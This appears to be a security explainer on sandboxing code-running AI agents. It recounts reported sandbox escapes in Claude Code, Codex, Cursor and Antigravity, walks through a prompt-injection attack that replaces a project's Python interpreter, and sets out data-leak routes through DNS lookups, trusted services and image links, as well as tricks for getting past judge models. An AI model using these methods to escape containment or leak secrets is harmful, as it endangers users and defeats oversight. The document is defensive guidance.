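Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports a flaw in Claude Code's own sandbox that lasted from October 2025 to March 2026. A null byte is a character that some programs treat as the end of text. According to the report, Anthropic fixed the flaw without publishing a bulletin or requesting a CVE number. Security teams often use CVE numbers to find installed software that needs updating, so an unannounced fix can leave old versions in use for longer.

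Anthropic says that gVisor, seccomp and the virtualisation software in its products have been dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it makes sense because many more people have attacked and repaired the widely used components.

### Settings that allow too much

Antigravity's macOS sandbox policy allowed every operation except those Google considered dangerous. Google therefore had to anticipate every macOS service and feature that could start a program outside the sandbox, and it missed at least one. Developers can also overlook a feature when they write a policy that blocks everything by default, but then a legitimate command fails and somebody notices.

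The Docker finding involved Docker's background service, which has more access than the agent and can start a container with almost any of the host's folders attached. A sandboxed command that can reach this service can use it to do things the sandbox forbids. The documentation for both Claude Code and Codex now covers such exceptions, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively means access to the host. A user who allows access to the socket so that Docker works may not realise this.

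Codex had a list of Git commands that it treated as harmless. It approved `git show`, which normally displays a past change, without checking the command's options. Matching commands by name was again the weakness, and here it let commands bypass the sandbox as well as the approval prompt. In its strictest approval mode, Codex now asks before running Git with options that write output or override settings.

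Network rules can also be too permissive. Cowork once let an attacker collect a user's files through an approved address, even though its virtual machine worked as intended.

### Programs that trust the agent's files

In four of Pillar's findings, the agent wrote inside the project and a program on the host did the rest. The Python case is the simplest:

1. Many Python projects contain their own copy of the interpreter, or a link to one, so that each project can use different libraries.
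2. An attacker's text leads the agent to replace that interpreter. The file is inside the project, so the sandbox permits the change.
3. Cursor's Python extension looks for interpreters in the project and runs the one it finds, to learn which version it is.
4. The extension isn't in the sandbox, so the replacement runs with the developer's permissions.

The other three findings worked in much the same way, through Git settings, hooks and editor tasks. The two MCP and settings-file attacks in *Takedown* were early examples of the same problem. In its June 2026 documentation, OpenAI already warned that other tools might later run files written in the sandbox.

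A malicious file can also come with the repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, a project's settings file defined a hook, which Claude Code ran during startup. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

Google downgraded both Antigravity reports because it considered the attacks difficult. An attacker would need to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. Vendors used similar reasoning to dismiss some of the findings in *Takedown*, and that reasoning seems too narrow here as well. Pillar lists no fix for either Antigravity finding. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors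 have issued patches. Pillar gives only one advisory for the Docker flaw, which affected three products, so users of each product should check that their version has the fix.

### Can a sandbox protect the host from its files?

Vendors can make the riskiest files read-only. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, MCP configuration, shell startup files, editor settings and the parts of `.git` that can start programs. It also blocks files that would make the working folder itself a Git repository with a different layout. Codex protects `.git`, including a Git folder stored elsewhere, and two agent settings folders.

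These lists block only what is on them. Claude Code's documented list doesn't include Python interpreters inside a project, so an attack like the one on Cursor might still work if the developer's editor runs them automatically. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list when it starts, so it doesn't protect the Git settings of a repository that the agent downloads later. For this reason, Anthropic recommends reviewing writable folders after unattended work.

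Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. In the Python example, the replacement interpreter could then do no more than the agent. They also suggest recording which files the agent wrote, so that an editor could prompt the user before running one. Both would require editor and extension makers to cooperate, and they mostly designed their tools assuming that a person had written the project's settings.

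A stronger boundary around the agent doesn't solve this problem. If an agent works in a virtual machine but shares its project folder with the host, the developer's editor can still open that folder and run what the agent left there. The developer can avoid this by keeping the editor's helpers inside the virtual machine too, or by copying only reviewed changes back to the host.

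## How should a code-running agent be set up?

Developers should set up a code-running agent so that hostile code can reach little of value and cannot send it out. Published guidance mostly recommends the same main measures: a sandbox, few permissions, little or no network access, and no long-lived credentials. It differs on how long a sandbox may last and who must approve exceptions, and some of it is too vague to test.

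### OWASP's guidelines

OWASP's entry on unexpected code execution, ASI05, contains seven preventive guidelines, which Velida quotes. In brief, they are:

1. Validate inputs and encode outputs, following the existing advice on improper output handling.
2. Keep agents from directly accessing production systems (the live ones that customers depend on), and test generated code before it goes there.
3. Ban `eval` in production agents. Use safe interpreters and taint tracking on generated code.
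4. Never run as root, the account with unlimited rights. Run code in sandboxed containers with strict limits, block packages with known flaws, keep files in one working directory where possible, and log changes to critical files.
5. Isolate each session, grant the least privilege, fail securely, and put a check between generating code and running it.
6. Require human approval for runs with extra rights, and keep the list of actions that need no approval under version control.
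7. Scan code before it runs, monitor it while it runs, watch for prompt-injection patterns, and log everything the agent generates and runs.

The third guideline makes more sense if it bans `eval` only in the agent's own process and allows a separate, isolated interpreter for code that the task needs. Taken literally, it would rule out the spreadsheet agent, whose job is to run generated Python.

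Playbook 3 in OWASP's threats guide recommends sandboxing code in isolated containers with no access to sensitive system resources or the broader network. It also recommends limiting processor use, memory and system calls, and automatically resetting or destroying the sandbox after each tool execution. Under the playbook, a human should verify generated code before it runs with elevated privileges, and the system should suspend any process that exceeds its resource limits.

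Anyone can test whether a sandbox still exists after a run, but Playbook 3's advice to restrict tools according to "real-time risk scoring" is much harder to test because OWASP doesn't say how to calculate the score or choose the threshold. ASI05's advice to watch for prompt-injection patterns has the same problem. Velida's sketch of such a check searches messages for four fixed phrases, which an attacker could easily reword.

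### Where other guidance agrees and conflicts

The NVIDIA red team's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is mainly about coding agents. It requires blocking network access to arbitrary sites, file writes outside the workspace, and all writes to an agent's configuration files. The red team allows no exceptions to the third control, even with the user's approval, so a person has to edit those files directly.

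Government agencies give broader advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends isolation, temporary credentials and settings that make an agent stop when it is uncertain. It also refers readers to NIST's zero trust architecture, in which a system checks every request, even if it comes from inside the network. In separate advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

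OWASP recommends keeping a sandbox for one session in ASI05, but for only one tool execution in Playbook 3. NVIDIA also accepts periodic rebuilding, such as weekly for a virtual machine. A weekly rebuild might suit one developer's machine but would be a bad choice for the spreadsheet company, because code from one customer's file could read data left by the previous customer.

ASI05's first guideline includes sanitising generated code, and its fourth requires a sandbox. NVIDIA calls sanitisation insufficient and sandboxing essential, which conflicts with ASI05 only if a company stops at the first guideline.

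A second model can be an extra check on the agent, but the setup has to remain safe when that model is wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest a secondary agent that validates new tasks before execution. However, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's testers routinely got past prompt rules and judging models by claiming to be administrators, leading the agent towards a harmful request over several messages, or asking it to install a malicious package.

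The spreadsheet agent runs unattended, so any action that would need human approval should fail. The joint guidance suggests requiring approval for network access where a mistake would do serious harm, and NVIDIA calls for fresh approval for every exception, because an attacker can exploit a saved approval later.

### Does the spreadsheet agent need code?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider a full range of solutions for repetitive tasks. If a company's customers only want totals and averages, fixed functions are enough. The company could use these for routine work and start a sandbox only for unplanned requests, such as the median order value by region.

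For those requests, a reasonable configuration would be:

| Setting | Choice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A new small virtual machine for each upload, started from a fixed image | Separates customers and keeps the code off the host's kernel |
| User | An unprivileged account with no way to gain root | Makes it harder to change the system or attack the boundary |
| Input | The uploaded file and this customer's past orders, both read-only | Stops the code from altering the originals |
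| Output | One empty directory, limited to 50 MB | Limits what the code can leave for other programs |
| Packages | Already in the image, with no installation during a run | Removes a common reason for network access |
| Limits | One processor, 1 GB of memory, 64 processes and 60 seconds per program | Stops one file from using up the service's resources |
| Network | None | Removes the direct route out |
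| Secrets | None | Leaves the code with no credential to steal |
| End | Destruction after the summary, or after ten minutes at most | Removes anything the code left behind |

These numbers are examples, and the company should set them a little above what its largest normal jobs use. Velida's container has a quarter of a processor and 512 MB of memory, but it only fetches records and doesn't have to load a large spreadsheet. NVIDIA says a virtual machine's overhead is often modest compared with the overhead of calling the model.

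The main change from the original design is the removal of the database credential from the interpreter. Before the run, the surrounding program looks up the logged-in customer's past orders and saves them as a second input file, so the generated code can compare the two files without a connection. The news site DIGIT reports similar advice from the NCSC, which considers the most robust choice for particularly high-risk work to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand.

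The sandbox should extract the column headers and sample rows that the surrounding program needs for its prompt, because a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the software that reads spreadsheets. It should return the results as JSON or plain text, since a pickle file could run code when the surrounding program loads it. Nothing outside the sandbox should execute a file from the output directory.

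### Controlling network access and credentials

Code in a sandbox can leak a secret if it can read the secret and contact an outside address. This can happen even if the sandbox works perfectly, because both actions are allowed. Removing either the secret or the connection prevents this leak, but removing both is safer in case one control fails.

If an agent needs network access, egress control should block every destination except those the task requires. A firewall or proxy outside the sandbox has to enforce the rules, so that generated code can't change them. The block also has to cover internal addresses, such as the metadata service from which Unit 42 obtained a cloud token.

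DNS lookups also need a rule, because a program can use them to leak a secret without opening a connection to the attacker. The program puts the secret into a name under a domain the attacker owns and looks that name up. The lookup reaches the attacker's name server, which logs the name. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, the servers that answer them. But an ordinary resolver would pass the lookup on to the attacker's server, so the resolver also has to refuse names that aren't on the permitted list.

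Attackers can get data out of a sandbox through destinations it permits. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes attacks that could send keys and other secrets out of NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox through trusted services such as GitHub and npm, a public source of JavaScript packages. The NCSC recommends lists of permitted connections or service-aware proxies, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A service-aware proxy can check what a request does as well as where it goes, so it can allow package downloads and refuse uploads. Downloads can still leak data if an attacker can see which ones occurred, as Meged showed with Hugging Face's public counters. A private copy of the approved packages avoids this, because outsiders can't see its download records.

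Developers often pass credentials to programs in environment variables to avoid saving them on disk. NVIDIA's red team considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in a container, but unsafe when an agent can run commands there, because one command can print all the variables. Its testers also found credentials in Git repositories, command histories and the files where command-line tools save logins.

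A temporary credential is better than a permanent one because it soon expires if stolen. But hostile code can use the credential while it is still valid, and a minute may be enough to copy a customer database. The credential must therefore also grant only the access the task needs, and ideally it stays outside the sandbox.

A broker makes this possible. It is a small program that holds the credential and makes permitted requests for the code in the sandbox. The spreadsheet company would need one if it couldn't tell in advance which orders a calculation required. It could work like this:

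1. When a session starts, the surrounding program opens a private channel between the new sandbox and the broker, and tells the broker which customer the channel belongs to.
2. The generated code asks for that customer's orders between two dates. The request has no field for a customer number.
3. The broker checks the dates and the number of requests so far. It identifies the customer from the channel, because the code could lie about an identifier in the request.
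4. The broker sends a fixed query to the database with its own credential and returns only the rows.
5. When the session ends, the broker closes the channel and refuses any later request on it.

As in Cloudflare's design, the code never receives the credential, but it can still misuse any operation the broker permits. The broker also becomes a target, so it should be small, treat every request as hostile and have only the database permissions it needs.

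An agent without network access can still leak secrets in its reply. NVIDIA's testers often got secrets out through the chat when they couldn't open a connection. The spreadsheet agent's sandbox should therefore contain only what the customer receiving the summary is allowed to see.

### The hostile cell again

If the customer from the first section uploads the same file to the version without a network or a broker, the new configuration makes no difference until the interpreter runs the extra lines.

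| What the extra lines try | What happens |
|---|---|
| Use the database credential | The code finds no credential and has no connection to the database |
| Read other customers' orders | The only orders in the sandbox are this customer's |
| Send data to an outside address | The virtual machine has no network |
| Change the uploaded file | The write fails because the input is read-only |
| Leave a program for the next session | The company destroys the machine, and the next upload gets a new one |
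| Run forever or fill the memory | The program stops at its limit and the customer gets an error |
| Break out of the virtual machine | This needs a flaw in the boundary, which the configuration can't rule out |
| Change the figures | Nothing stops this |

The false figures are the most likely remaining harm. The extra lines can leave some orders out of a total or print a comment that misleads the model when it writes the summary. A customer who tampers with their own file mostly deceives themselves, unless the company's staff use the summary to approve a refund or set a credit limit. The risk is greater if an innocent customer uploads a file that a supplier has tampered with. NVIDIA explicitly excludes manipulated output from its sandboxing guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

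The company can reduce this risk by calculating important totals in its own reviewed code and comparing them with the summary. This check doesn't work for unusual questions that only the generated code can answer. For those, the company could label the result as unverified and let the customer see the code and the rows it used.

A tampered supplier file could also leak data through the customer's browser. The extra lines could read the customer's past orders and get the model to put them in the web address of an image in the summary. If the page can load images from any address, the browser would send those orders to the attacker, even if the sandbox has no network access. The summary page should block outside images as well as scripts.

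Someone could also upload thousands of files and use the full 60 seconds for each one. The limits in the table apply to single programs, so the company needs a separate limit on uploads per customer.

### Tests with pass conditions

The company should test the sandbox by running small programs in it directly rather than asking the model to write them, because a refusal by the model could look like a successful block. It should also run each test once with the relevant control switched off, to confirm that the test can fail.

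| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Write to system folders, the home folder and both input files | Every write fails, and the input files are unchanged |
| Write one byte more than the output directory allows | The write fails, and other sessions still have disk space |
| Contact a test server by name and by number, an internal address and the cloud metadata service | Every attempt fails, and the test server's log is empty |
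| Look up a unique name under a domain that the company owns | The domain's name server receives no query |
| Give the surrounding program a fake credential, then search the sandbox's environment, files and process list for it | The search finds nothing |
| Exceed the time, memory and process limits, one at a time | Each program stops at its limit, and a second customer's job finishes at normal speed |
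| Leave a marker in every writable place, then start another customer's session | The new session can't find the marker |
| Start a job with the isolation software disabled | The agent refuses to run the code |
| If there is a broker, request another customer's data and repeat an old request after the session ends | The broker refuses and logs both requests |

The network tests have to check whether data arrived at the receiving end. A program may report an error even though the data got through, for example if the firewall blocks only the reply.

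The test for leftover state should also cover storage outside the sandbox, such as a shared cache on the host, because destroying the virtual machine wouldn't clear it. Velida points out that all sessions of his chatbot share a cache of tool results, so it could serve one session's result to another. Sharing a cache is acceptable with a single user, but the spreadsheet company would need a separate one for each customer.

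The company should repeat the tests after every change to the image, the network rules or the virtualisation software. These tests show that a control blocks known attempts, but the boundary may still have undiscovered flaws.

### What to log and how to respond

Velida's chatbot records the name of every tool it calls, which is informative because each tool does only one thing. For a code-running agent, the same log would only say "run Python" over and over. The spreadsheet company needs to record:

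- the customer, the session, and a fingerprint of the uploaded file
- the model version and the text it received
- every generated program in full, with its output
- the sandbox image, the time and resources used, and how each run ended
- refused writes and connections, and every request to a broker

The surrounding program and the host should write these records, because hostile code could falsify any log it can edit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a human has reviewed it. The logs will contain customers' data and possibly the attacker's instructions, so the company should restrict who can read them and treat them as untrusted input if it gives them to another agent.

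In this setup, an attempt to open a network connection is a useful warning sign because normal calculations don't need one. The company should first check whether any of its Python libraries try to connect to the internet on their own, since those attempts would cause false alarms. A timeout is a weaker sign because a large file can also cause one.

When an alert arrives, the surrounding program should pause the virtual machine and hold back the summary. The company should save a copy of the machine before destroying it, because automatic destruction would erase the evidence. The company should then close any broker channel, find the text that influenced the model and search other uploads for that text. The broker's log and the sandbox's input files show which data the code could have read.

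If the code may have escaped, the company should treat the host as compromised, replace every credential stored on it and rebuild it from a clean image. The company also needs an emergency shutdown that stops all its agents at once, which the NCSC recommends, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. In Velida's system, the agent has its own identity, and disabling that identity makes all tool calls fail while the rest of the application keeps running.

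A single refused connection shouldn't trigger the full shutdown, because any customer could then take the service offline with one spreadsheet. The company could stop only the affected session at first, and stop everything if several sessions raise the same alert or there are signs of an escape. The joint guidance also recommends testing incident response procedures in advance.

### Do these measures reduce incidents?

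The case for this setup rests mostly on expert judgement and demonstrated attacks. OWASP, NVIDIA and the joint guidance don't compare incident rates between organisations with and without these controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that existing tests of agents may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use.

The closest thing to evidence is NVIDIA's account of six months of testing agents. Strict egress controls forced the testers to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. Agents that answered only authorised users were also significantly harder to test. NVIDIA saw these controls hinder attacks firsthand, but it gives no success rates or number of agents, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own OpenShell.

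Security measures reportedly limited the damage in one incident. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes a test case from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the agents had unrestricted access to the open internet. The institute's report identifies human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage, though one case can't show how much worse the outcome would have been without them. ICAEW also describes human vigilance as more important than technical barriers for more capable agents. That view is hard to reconcile with how few of Anthropic's testers rejected a clearly dangerous command.
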